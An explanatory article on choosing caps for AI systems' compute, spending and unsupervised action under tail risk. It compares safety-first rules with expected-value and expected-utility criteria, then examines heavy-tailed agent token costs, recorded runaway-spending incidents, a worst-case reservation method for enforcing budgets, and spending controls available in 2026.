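# Limiting the resources of AI systems under tail risk by shortfall probability or by expected value

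## The objectives that can set a cap

The people who build, run or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often set caps, which are upper limits on the compute, money or unsupervised action a system may use. Compute means the chips and computing work that go into training and running AI, and engineers often count it in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Money covers the fees for running a model and anything the system buys on its own. Unsupervised action is whatever the system may do before a person reviews it, and overseers can measure it in steps or hours.

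Caps are set at different scales. A programmer may cap the budget of one agent (a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions) for one task. Managers may cap the monthly spending of all a company's agents, and the leaders of an AI laboratory may cap how widely they run a model they do not fully trust. A government, or several governments by treaty, may cap the compute anyone uses for training. In each case, a looser cap allows more useful work but increases exposure to tail risk, the risk from rare outcomes far worse than the typical one. A cap of zero eliminates the benefit along with the risk, so whoever sets the cap needs an objective, a rule for ranking uncertain outcomes.

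One family of objectives is called safety-first. These objectives set a floor, the lowest outcome the decision-maker will accept, and keep the chance of falling below it (the shortfall probability) small. The other family maximises an average, either of the outcomes themselves or of their value to the decision-maker.

The floor depends on who is deciding. It may be solvency for a firm, a loss limit for a team with a budget, or human survival for a government considering the most dangerous systems. Insurers were asking how small a chance of ruin is acceptable long before computers existed. In *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, Borch quotes a remark by Guldberg, by then more than fifty years old, that the answer depends on subjective judgement or external conditions. Borch preferred to express a company's objectives as a utility function, which generally identifies a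 single best reinsurance arrangement.

To compare the objectives, suppose a company is choosing between a high and a low compute cap for its software agents. The outcome $X$ is its net gain over the year in millions of dollars, after paying for any damage the agents cause. Under the high cap, $X$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8. Under the low cap, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. In both cases $X$ follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This assumption is optimistic, because extreme losses are far more frequent under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average.

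### Expected value and expected utility

Expected value is the probability-weighted average of outcomes. If outcome $x_i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$\mathrm{E}(X)=\sum_i p_i\,x_i .$$

The expected value is 10 under the high cap and 6 under the low one, so a company that maximises expected value takes the high cap, even if the standard deviation is 80. The case for this rule is strong when there are many small, independent decisions, because good and bad luck largely cancel and the total comes out close to the sum of the expected values. The argument fails once a single bad outcome can end the series of decisions.

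Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to the decision-maker:

$$\mathrm{E}(U(X))=\sum_i p_i\,U(x_i).$$

The function $U$ represents the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If the decision-maker is risk-averse, $U$ flattens as $x$ grows, so each further gain adds less utility and a sure amount is preferred to a gamble with the same average. A convenient choice is $U(x)=-e^{-ax}$, where a larger $a$ means more risk aversion. When outcomes are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, ranking by this utility is the same as ranking by $\mu-a\sigma^2/2$. At $a=0.1$ the high cap scores 6.8 and the low cap 5.8. At $a=0.2$ the high cap scores 3.6 and the low cap 5.6. The ranking switches at about $a=0.13$, so a company that adopts expected utility still has to determine how risk-averse it is before it can set a cap.

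The case for expected utility rests mostly on axioms. *Catastrophical Risk* (2002) states the standard theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms must rank gambles by expected utility. Two of these axioms are hard for safety-first rules to satisfy. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C. Continuity requires that, if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C is still better than B when the chance of C is small enough. Theorists usually add that $U$ should have an upper and a lower limit, because an infinite expected gain or loss would outweigh everything else in any comparison.

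### Safety-first rules and CVaR

The British economist A. D. Roy proposed the oldest of the safety-first rules in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952). For a given floor $f$, the decision-maker should

$$\text{minimise } \Pr(X<f).$$

If the floor is 0, a shortfall means losing money. The probability of a shortfall is 10.6 percent under the high cap and 0.13 percent under the low one. Roy's rule therefore leads to the low cap, even though the high cap has the higher expected value.

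An exact shortfall probability requires the whole distribution, which people rarely have. As Browne (1999), in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, recounts, Roy used Chebyshev's inequality instead. Whatever the distribution, an outcome at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean has probability at most $1/k^2$. The floor lies $(\mu-f)/\sigma$ standard deviations below the mean, so whenever the mean is above the floor,

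$$\Pr(X<f)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu-f)^2}.$$

Minimizing this bound is the same as maximizing the safety-first ratio $(\mu-f)/\sigma$. With a floor of 0, the ratio is 1.25 under the high cap, which gives a bound of 64 percent, and 3 under the low cap, which gives a bound of 11 percent. The bounds rank the two caps correctly but are far higher than the actual shortfall probabilities. *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics* (Atwood, Watts and Helmers, 1985) notes that such bounds tend to be quite conservative.

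If outcomes are normally distributed, the ratio gives the shortfall probability exactly, as $\Phi(-(\mu-f)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the bound isn't needed. For other distributions the ratio can mislead, because two caps with the same mean and standard deviation get the same ratio however much their tails differ. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) partly corrects this with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which adjusts for skewness and other departures from normality.

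Raise the floor to 7, perhaps because the company owes its lenders 7 million. Now the shortfall probability is 35 percent under the high cap and 69 percent under the low cap, and Roy's rule leads to the high cap. The switch comes where the two ratios are equal:

$$\frac{10-f}{8}=\frac{6-f}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=4.67 .$$

Outcomes under the low cap cluster around 6, so a shortfall is unlikely when the floor is 0 but likely when it is 7. "Safety-first" therefore does not mean "cautious" in the everyday sense, and the same arithmetic explains why an agent close to ruin gambles. Baumol (1963), in *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection*, pointed out that an investment with a wide spread can be relatively safe if its mean is high enough. Browne found that, over many periods, strategies that minimise the chance of a shortfall also maximise the chance of reaching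 a goal, but carry substantial investment risk.

If one cap had the lower shortfall probability at every possible floor, the choice between caps would not depend on where the floor was set. This condition is called first-degree stochastic dominance. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) gives the classic result that everyone whose utility never falls as the outcome rises will rank the dominant option at least as high as the other. *Safety-First, Stochastic Dominance, and Optimal Portfolio Choice* (Bawa, 1978) describes such tests as a way to narrow the options to an admissible set, from which each person chooses according to their preferences. In the two-cap example, the tests eliminate neither cap, because the cumulative curves cross at 4.67.

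The rule of Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, keeps the floor and brings the mean back:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{E}(X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(X<f)\le\alpha .$$

With a floor of 0 and a limit $\alpha$ of 5 percent, only the low cap qualifies, so the rule selects it. If the limit is raised to 15 percent, both caps qualify, and the rule selects the high cap because it has the higher mean. With a floor of 7 and a limit of 5 percent, neither cap qualifies, so the rule gives no answer.

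Atwood and colleagues show what a floor can cost under a rule of this type, using the example of a firm that chooses among six activities, with ten observations of the income from each. Without a floor, the best plan had a mean income of $161,088. A plan under which no observed income fell below $90,000 had a mean of $159,621, and raising the floor to $95,000 reduced the mean to $154,074. Limits of 0, 5 and 10 percent on the probability of falling below the floor all produced the same plan, because ten observations cannot distinguish probabilities smaller than one in ten. This is a serious problem for tail risk, because no record of past outcomes will show whether a cap keeps the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe below one in a thousand. An estimate of that chance has to come from a model of how the catastrophe would happen.

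Kataoka (1963), in *A stochastic programming model*, turned the problem round. The decision-maker fixes the probability and looks for the highest floor:

$$\text{maximise } f\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(X<f)\le\alpha .$$

For normal outcomes the floor is $\mu-k\sigma$, which is also the form of Baumol's criterion, with $k=1.645$ when the tolerance $\alpha$ is 5 percent. At that tolerance the low cap has a floor of 2.7 and the high cap has a floor of −3.2. At a tolerance of 30 percent the high cap has the higher floor, 5.8 against 5.0. The floors are equal, at 4.67, when the tolerance is 25 percent. Roy's and Kataoka's rules use the same two curves of shortfall probability against the floor, but Roy's compares the caps' shortfall probabilities at a given floor, while Kataoka's compares their floors at a given shortfall probability.

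In finance, Kataoka's floor is the value at risk: the outcome that the decision-maker misses with probability $\alpha$. It leaves open what happens in the cases that miss it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst given share of cases. For a continuous distribution, with $q_\alpha$ as the value at risk,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathrm{E}\left(X \mid X\le q_\alpha\right).$$

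In the worst 5 percent of cases, the high cap averages −6.5 and the low cap averages 1.9. These averages are the CVaRs of the two caps. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also describes CVaR as an expected value computed with probabilities shifted towards the bad cases. The shift makes the expected value as bad as possible without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when $\alpha$ is 5 percent.

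How far we can trust a value at risk or a CVaR depends on how well we know the tail. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers a decision-maker who knows only the mean and the standard deviation. The worst possible value at risk and the worst possible CVaR then both equal $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. At 5 percent, that is −24.9 for the high cap and −2.7 for the low one, even though the low cap's floor is positive under a normal distribution.

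### Whether safety first is a kind of expected utility

Take a utility function shaped like a single step: $U(x)=1$ if $x\ge f$, and $U(x)=0$ if $x<f$. Its expected value is

$$\mathrm{E}(U(X))=\Pr(X\ge f)=1-\Pr(X<f).$$

Maximising this expected utility minimises the shortfall probability, so Roy's rule is a case of expected utility maximisation and satisfies both independence and continuity. The literature has sometimes presented the two as rivals. *Safety First* (Levy and Sarnat, 1972) is subtitled "An Expected Utility Principle", while a published reply, *Comment* (1974), contrasted Harry Markowitz's investor, who maximises expected utility, with Roy's, who wants to survive economically. The mathematics allows both descriptions. However, the step function violates a further assumption that economists usually add. Robison (1994) notes in *Expanding the Set of Expected Utility and Mean Standard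 Deviation Consistent Models* that the usual model has a smooth utility function with diminishing returns everywhere, which excludes functions that jump.

The step is flat on both sides, and this is the real objection to Roy's rule. Falling short by a dollar counts the same as falling short by everything. At floor 7 the high cap misses less often than the low cap, 35 percent of the time against 69, but when it misses it does so by 5.4 on average, against 2.0. Averaged over all cases, hits included, the shortfall is 1.9 under the high cap and 1.4 under the low cap, so a company that minded the depth would reverse Roy's choice. Atwood and colleagues use a measure from Peter Fishburn, the lower partial moment, that covers both attitudes:

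$$\rho(a,f)=\int_{-\infty}^{f}(f-x)^a\,p(x)\,dx ,$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the outcome. With $a=0$ this is the shortfall probability, with $a=1$ the average depth, and with larger $a$ the deepest shortfalls weigh most.

Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, defend the flat step, suggesting that it may be better to treat all returns below a survival threshold as equally risky. This seems right for a true survival threshold, since a bankrupt firm gains little from having failed narrowly and an extinct species gains nothing. But it seems plainly wrong for a loss limit that a manager picked as a round number.

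Often the decision-maker does not know quite where the floor is. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that this uncertainty is enough to turn the step into any utility function one likes. Let the target $T$ be random and independent of the outcome. The chance of meeting it is

$$\Pr(X\ge T)=\sum_i p_i\,\Pr(T\le x_i),$$

which is the formula for expected utility with $U(x)=\Pr(T\le x)$. They prove that nobody can tell from choices alone whether a person who obeys the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. If low targets are the likeliest and higher ones become steadily less likely, the resulting utility is risk-averse. If outcomes have a best and a worst value and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, the utility is a straight line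 and the rule is plain expected value.

In the two-cap example, suppose the company's lenders might call in their 7 million, so the floor is either 7 million or 0. The low cap is better as long as the chance of the higher floor is below about 24 percent. This result assumes that the floor is independent of the outcome, which it may not be, since a market crash can both shrink the company's gains and lead its lenders to call in the loan. The probability of meeting the floor is still well defined in that case, but a single utility curve can no longer represent it.

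No utility function reproduces Telser's rule, because the rule violates independence, which requires that mixing two options equally with the same third option leave the preference between them unchanged. Suppose the limit on shortfall probability is 5 percent. Option A has a 5 percent shortfall probability and a mean of 10, B has no shortfall risk and a mean of 6, and C has an 8 percent shortfall probability. A and B are both within the limit, so the rule selects A for its higher mean. An even mixture of A and C has a shortfall probability of 6.5 percent, which exceeds the limit, while an even mixture of B and C has 4 percent, which is within it. The rule therefore selects the mixture with B over the mixture with A, reversing the original preference.

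The violation makes the company's choice depend on when it must commit. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the company has to accept C, and if it avoids C, it may choose between A and B. If it must commit before the toss, the limit forces it to plan for B. If it can wait until it knows it has avoided C, it can take A, although nothing about A or B has changed. Continuity fails as well. If A is modified to include a one-in-a-million chance of getting C instead, the shortfall probability rises above 5 percent, and the limit rules out the modified option however large its mean. Arzac, who credits Borch with the observation that no utility function can represent a fixed limit, concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility should not use one.

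Arzac's alternative is to put a price on the shortfall. By a theorem of Markowitz, anyone who looks only at the mean and the shortfall probability, and who accepts the axioms, must maximise

$$\mathrm{E}(X)-c\,\Pr(X<f)$$

for some constant $c$. The matching utility function is a straight line that drops by $c$ below the floor. In the example with floor 0, the company should take the low cap if it counts a shortfall as an extra loss of more than about 38 million dollars, and the high cap otherwise.

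A fixed limit on the chance of ruin can select a portfolio that would not be the best choice at any price $c$ on that chance. In a small case of Arzac's with two assets, loosening the limit moves the investor from a portfolio with a 35 percent chance of ruin and a mean of 0.89 to one with 55 percent and 0.97, and then to one with 75 percent and 1.12. A coin toss between the first and last portfolios also has a 55 percent chance of ruin, but its mean is about 1.0, so the middle portfolio is never the best choice at any $c$. Arzac shows that this cannot happen when the assets are jointly normal and their means exceed the floor. According to Atwood and colleagues, Pyle and Turnovsky (1970) had found a similar agreement. When the mean and variance determine the whole distribution and investors cannot borrow or lend, a suitable expected-utility model gives the same solutions as safety-first. If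 investors can borrow, or can lend without risk, the results differ.

A fixed limit can still be useful, because a regulator can announce a 5 percent limit before people agree on how bad a shortfall would be, and for human survival they may never agree. But the limit implies a weight on shortfalls relative to other outcomes that nobody has stated, and that weight changes with the options available.

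People's own choices do not settle which family is right. In *The safety first expected utility model*, Levy and Levy (2009) found in experiments that a wish to avoid disaster led to choices that risk aversion cannot explain and sometimes contradicts. Safety first alone did not explain the choices either, and they proposed a weighted average of Roy's criterion and ordinary expected utility. The experiments show how people choose, but someone setting a cap for others may want a better standard.

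### Hazard, and how it accumulates

The rules above treat the outcome as a single draw. A catastrophe from a running AI system could come in any month, and the natural measure for that is the hazard: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write $h(t)$ for the hazard at time $t$ and $H$ for its total over a period of length $T$. The chance of getting through a short interval $dt$ is $1-h(t)\,dt$, and multiplying these chances together gives $e^{-H}$ for the whole period. So

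$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe by } T)=1-e^{-H},\qquad H=\int_0^T h(t)\,dt .$$

When $H$ is small, the probability is nearly equal to $H$. A hazard of 0.1 percent a month adds up to $H=0.12$ over ten years, which gives a probability of 11.3 percent. At 1 percent a month, $H$ is 1.2 and the probability is 70 percent, not the 120 percent that simply adding the monthly hazards would suggest. Any constant hazard, however low, brings the probability arbitrarily close to 1 if it lasts long enough. But a hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a month and halves every year adds up to only 0.024 over all time, so the chance that the catastrophe never happens is almost 98 percent.

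If the floor is survival, the shortfall probability is $1-e^{-H}$, and the safety-first rules apply directly. Roy's rule then means minimising $H$. A Telser limit of 5 percent over ten years limits $H$ to 0.051, or about 0.043 percent a month if the decision-maker spreads it evenly. The length of the period matters as much as the percentage, since the same monthly figure held for fifty years would give a shortfall probability of about 23 percent.

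Not every risk comes by the month. Some of it may attach to steps of capability: each time developers build a more capable system there is a chance that it does something nobody foresaw, whether the step took them a month or a year. With a hazard $h$ per month of use and a risk $\delta$ per step, $T$ months and $n$ steps give roughly

$$H=hT+\delta n .$$

Suppose, again only for illustration, that $h$ is 0.02 percent and $\delta$ is 1 percent, and that developers want to climb ten steps. At one step a month the climb takes ten months, $H$ is 0.102, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.7 percent. At one step a year it takes 120 months, $H$ is 0.124, and the chance is 11.7 percent. Going slowly makes the whole climb slightly more dangerous because the risk per step is the same and the systems are in use for longer. It makes the climb safer only if the extra time lowers the risks themselves, for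 instance if safety research brings $\delta$ below 0.78 percent. Over the first ten months alone, however, the slow developers take one step at most, and their risk is no more than 1.2 percent. A decision-maker who counts risk per calendar month will therefore tend to favour delay, while one who counts it per step will want to know whether the delay would lower the risks.

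## Spending limits on software agents

A company that runs agents on another firm's language model pays by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. The provider charges for the tokens the model reads (input) and those it writes (output). In each round of an agent's work, the model reads the task and the history so far, then writes an instruction such as "run the tests". A program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the history, so the model has more to read in the next round. The agent may also pay for web searches, computing time or goods.

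The model rereads the history in every round, so costs grow faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over ten rounds and 10.1 million over a hundred. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with providers' discount for text the model has recently read.

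### Why the costs have a heavy tail

The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Among runs on the same problem, the most expensive typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Experts' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to cost. The models' own forecasts were too low, and their correlation with actual costs was at most 0.39.

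Bai and colleagues report that success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models also spent more on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, probably because they cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that some agents keep generating text after they have a working solution. It also describes an attempt to save money in which removing 38 percent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 7 percent, because the agent used extra rounds to recover what was missing.

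Retries alone do not produce a heavy tail. If every attempt costs the same and fails with the same probability, very long runs are exponentially rare. The tail becomes heavy when failure also multiplies the spending, for instance because the agent responds to each failure by starting more sub-agents (agents to which it delegates part of the task). Suppose, as an illustration, that the total cost starts at $1 and doubles with every failed round, and that each round fails with probability $p$. The chance that the cost $X$ reaches at least $2^n$ dollars is then $p^n$, which at those points is the same as

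$$\Pr(X\ge x)=x^{-\log_2(1/p)} .$$

The exponent is about −1.5 at a failure rate of 35 percent and −1 at 50 percent, where the average cost is infinite. A modest rise in the failure rate can therefore make an affordable agent too risky to run without a spending cap.

The cost of a single run is hard to predict, but setting a cap only requires knowing the distribution of costs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that predicting this distribution for a new task takes little compute. The distribution also depends on how the task is worded. Replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token spending by 30 percent.

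### Recorded overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed cases in which agents spent more than their users intended. The cases date from 2023 to 2026 and come from 21 frameworks (toolkits for building agents). Khan started with popular open-source projects that offered a cost or token limit or had a public complaint about runaway spending. He searched their issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "budget", found 167 candidates and kept 110. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which the developers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

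A second person, who had not seen Khan's labels, sorted the entries into the same four classes: fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, developers' statements and feature requests. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Agreement on causes was much lower, at 0.44, so the counts by cause are rough. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the software hid or miscounted, and 13 involved histories that kept growing. In 12 the framework had no working cap, and in 11 delegation to several sub-agents caused the problem.

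Most of the documented losses are small by corporate standards. The largest was about $2,150, for one user. Another user lost $235 in four days to a coding agent that got stuck repeatedly compressing its own history. Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case where they had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it.

The catalogue gives no estimate of how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had shown signs of the problem, and nobody counted the runs that went well. The catalogue also omits private incidents and closed commercial products. As a check, Khan looked at 20 projects selected by popularity alone and found qualifying reports in 12. This makes it unlikely that the search terms created the pattern, but it doesn't measure what share of runs or users were affected.

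Other sources report larger losses. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted record and made over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays a report by the news outlet Axios about an unnamed company that had set no usage limits for its employees. The $500 million figure is secondhand, and it covers a whole workforce rather than one stuck agent.

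### Reserving the worst case before each call

The obvious way to enforce a cap is to add up the charges and stop once they reach it. But the charge for a call arrives only after the call, so the last one can go over. Khan tests an alternative that sets aside the worst-case cost in advance:

1. Before each call, the program estimates the most that the call could cost. For the input, it counts the bytes of text, which normally exceed the tokens, and adds a safety margin where the provider's counting requires one. For the output, it assumes that the model will write as much as the request allows.
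2. If this amount is more than what remains under the cap, the program does not send the call. Otherwise it subtracts the amount.
3. When the provider reports the actual charge, the program returns the difference.

Write $r_i$ for the amount reserved for call $i$, $c_i$ for its actual cost and $B$ for the cap. If the estimates are high enough, then

$$\sum_i c_i\;\le\;\sum_i r_i\;\le\;B ,$$

where $r_i$, for a finished call, means the part of the reservation that the program has kept. The bound holds in every case, however heavy the tail and however badly the agent behaves. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar design, which charges each reservation to the agent and to all the agents above it in the chain of delegation. If a call breaks off and nobody can tell what it cost, the system charges the full reservation.

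Khan compared the reservation method with five existing arrangements on a task that traps the agent in a retry loop. With a cap of 2 cents, all five overspent in all 30 runs, and the reservation method never did. Some of the five limit rounds instead of dollars, which works poorly when rounds differ in price. In a test with a cap of about half a cent, one agent limited to five rounds spent 14 times the cap. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so a further 160 runs, most of them with randomness, are better evidence. The method never exceeded the cap in those either.

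Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it if they all check the balance before any of them records a charge. In another of Khan's experiments, three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 thousandths of a cent, and each call cost 23. When each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the charge afterwards, all three saw the full balance and together spent 69 in all 30 trials. When the program reserved 31 for each call and handled one reservation at a time, only the first call went ahead. Khan's own software, written in the programming language Rust, goes further by making it impossible to copy a budget or spend it twice. For a single agent, however, a four-line counter with the same estimates did just as well.

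The guarantee ties up money that the calls don't use. Khan's default estimates reserve 4 to 6 times the actual cost. An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowers the median to 2.1 times, and requesting an exact token count from the provider lowers it to nearly 1 but delays each call by one to two seconds. The program returns the excess after each call, so over-reservation matters most when many calls run at once or the balance is nearly used up. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the program completed 22 tasks and blocked 18, although it had spent only 4 cents. The half-cent cap was too small for the estimator, so the program blocked every call to one of the models.

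The guarantee also depends on honest and timely reports from the provider. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of each charge, two thirds of the sessions exceeded the cap, by 14 percent on average.

Many models reason at length before they answer, and the provider bills for those tokens even when the user never sees them. According to Khan, these hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output, and the output limit in the request does not cover them. An estimate based on that limit may therefore be too low, in which case the inequality fails. Khan advises operators to rely first on the provider's own controls over reasoning.

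This does not hold for every model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the `max_tokens` setting as a hard limit on the model's total output per request, and advises users to allow at least 64,000 tokens at the highest effort settings to leave the model room to think. A program can recover the guarantee by reserving enough money for all of those tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, this means reserving 96 cents for each call, including calls that end up costing 2 cents.

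### Bounds on the average and bounds on the tail

In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) prove that agents cannot together exceed the top-level budget if every agent's own costs, plus the budgets it hands to its sub-agents, fit within the budget it received. A manager who divides a budget this way knows before the work starts that total spending will stay within it. In one of the paper's examples, the top agent has 500,000 tokens and gives its three sub-agents 160,000 between them. Retries draw on the same budget, so they cannot increase it.

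The proof assumes that every step has a fixed, known cost. If costs are random, the guarantee limits only the expected value of the total cost $C$, so that $\mathrm{E}(C)\le B$. This is adequate for someone who pays for thousands of unrelated jobs, but it gives little protection on a single job. By Markov's inequality, a cost that averages at most $B$ can still reach ten times $B$ with a probability of up to 10 percent.

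To limit the probability of a large overrun, Talluri and colleagues turn to the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. If the job has at most $n$ steps and no step can cost more than $M$, they give

$$\Pr(C\ge B+t)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{nM^2}\right).$$

They use $n=50$ and $M=6{,}000$ tokens. With an illustrative budget of 100,000 tokens, the formula guarantees only that the chance of overrunning by 10,000 tokens or more is at most 89 percent. The bound falls to 5 percent for an overrun of 52,000. An operator who wanted at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 100,000 tokens would therefore have to plan for an average of 48,000. The average-cost rule would let the operator plan for an average of 100,000.

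The inequality has a further limitation, which matters more for agents that get stuck. It limits how far total token use can stray from the sum of the amounts expected at each step, given everything that has happened up to that step. Once an agent is in a loop, its expected token use at the next step is high too, so that sum rises with the total. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether an agent uses 6,000 tokens on each of 50 steps or none at all. The average is 150,000 tokens. With $B$ at that level, the formula gives a chance of about one in 70 billion of reaching twice the average, but the true chance is one half. The formula is valid only if the expected token use, added up step by step, stays within $B$ on every path the agent might take, and a bound on the overall average does not ensure this.

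Multiplying the two caps gives a cruder but certain bound of 300,000 tokens. Reservation likewise adds up worst cases, so it requires no assumption about how one step's usage depends on another's.

### A $10 cap and a $30 cap

To see how strict the cap should be, suppose a job costs at least $1, and its cost exceeds $x$ dollars with probability $x^{-1.5}$. This is a continuous version of the heavy tail of the doubling agent with a 35 percent failure rate. The job is worth $20 if finished and nothing otherwise.

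Suppose the agent has spent $x$ dollars without finishing. The chance that it finishes within the next dollar is about $1.5/x$, so that dollar buys an expected value of

$$20\times\frac{1.5}{x}=\frac{30}{x}.$$

This is more than a dollar as long as $x$ is below 30, so expected value says to stop at $30. The chance of finishing keeps falling because a job that has already cost a lot is probably one of the bad ones. With a cap of $c$, the chance of finishing is $1-c^{-1.5}$ and the average cost is $3-2c^{-0.5}$. The expected net value is therefore

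$$20\,(1-c^{-1.5})-(3-2c^{-0.5})=17-20c^{-1.5}+2c^{-0.5}.$$

| Cap per job | Jobs finished | Average cost | Net value per job | Loss if 200 jobs all hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 91.1% | $2.11 | $16.11 | $1,000 |
| $10 | 96.8% | $2.37 | $17.00 | $2,000 |
| $30 | 99.4% | $2.63 | $17.24 | $6,000 |
| $100 | 99.9% | $2.80 | $17.18 | $20,000 |
| None | 100% | $3.00 | $17.00 | No limit |

Suppose an operator runs 200 such jobs at once, and a loss of more than $2,000 would close the business. If the jobs are independent, the $30 cap is safe, because total spending averages $527 and the chance that it exceeds $2,000 is less than one in a hundred billion. But the jobs may share a cause of failure, such as a corrupted file that all of them read or a faulty update to the model. If all 200 loop at once, each reaches its cap and the operator loses $6,000. To rule out a loss of more than $2,000,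 the operator needs a cap of at most $10 per job, which is $2,000 divided by 200.

Expected value does not reflect the risk of jobs failing together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are correlated. Each job nets $17.24 on average under the $30 cap in either case, and correlation affects only how the bad outcomes are grouped. The average was trusted because the risk was spread across 200 jobs, but a failure that hits many jobs at once removes that protection.

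The stricter cap costs 24 cents a job, or $49 for the whole batch, and lowers the largest possible loss by $4,000. The $10 cap has the same net value as no cap, because it reduces the value of finished work by 63 cents per job and saves 63 cents of spending in the tail. Net value varies so little between $10 and $100 that the operator can choose the cap almost entirely for its effect on the worst case. This is no longer true below $10, and a $5 cap costs more than a dollar a job.

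The gap may be even smaller in practice, because the example assumes that every job would finish eventually. If one job in a hundred could never finish, the best cap by expected value would drop from $30 to about $17. If one in twenty could never finish, it would drop to about $11. A strict cap costs more when the job is more valuable. A job worth $200 has a best cap of $300, and lowering it to $10 would cost $5.77, or about 3 percent of the job's net value.

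The case for the $10 cap also depends on the operator meaning "never" literally. If the 200 jobs always have the same outcome, the $30 cap leads to the $6,000 loss in 0.6 percent of batches. An operator who accepted a 1 percent shortfall probability per batch could keep the $30 cap. But with a batch every working day, about 250 a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be 78 percent.

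A cap on the whole batch would do better than either. The operator could let each job spend up to $30 but stop all of them once the total reached $2,000. In ordinary batches the joint cap would almost never be reached, and the jobs would net $17.24. In a shared loop it would stop them at about $10 each.

### Controls available in 2026

Some tools allow such a joint cap, and others cap only one run at a time. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap shared by all the agents in a session, several of which may work in parallel. The platform checks the total before each request to the model and pauses the session once the total reaches the cap, so each agent can overshoot by one request. A session with a cap of 50 cents may stop at 53. With 20 agents whose requests cost up to a dollar each, the overshoot could reach $20, so an operator with a hard floor should set the cap lower by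 that amount.

A customer can also set a budget on a deployment, a standing arrangement that starts sessions automatically. The platform then applies the cap to each session separately and does not limit the total. An operator who started the 200 jobs through a deployment with a $30 cap could be charged the full $6,000. The cap covers charges for model use, web searches and running time, but not damage the agent does elsewhere.

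Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly cap on an entire organisation's spending on Anthropic's agent in the messaging service Slack. Docker's *Budget* describes caps that a programmer can set on the money, tokens or time used in a run, with none set by default. According to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*, the ride-hailing company Uber allows each employee $1,500 of tokens a month per coding tool. The finance company Ramp's economist says in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that staff may not use the most advanced models for certain tasks that repeat overnight, such as a daily news briefing.

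A cap also fails if it resets automatically. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, left a coding agent running over a weekend. Whenever the balance ran low, the account bought another $1,000 of tokens without requiring approval. Jenkins had no spending limit, though many of the company's employees did.

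For purchases outside the model, payment networks issue credentials that only a particular agent can use. In Visa's version, according to CoinGecko, the customer sets a spending limit and a list of approved merchants, and can revoke access at any time. In the early rollout the customer also approves each purchase, but Visa expects to relax this requirement as trust grows. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* reports that Visa extended its programme for such payments to Latin America and Asia in April 2026. Mastercard has added a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised, which should help settle disputes over who pays for an agent's mistake.

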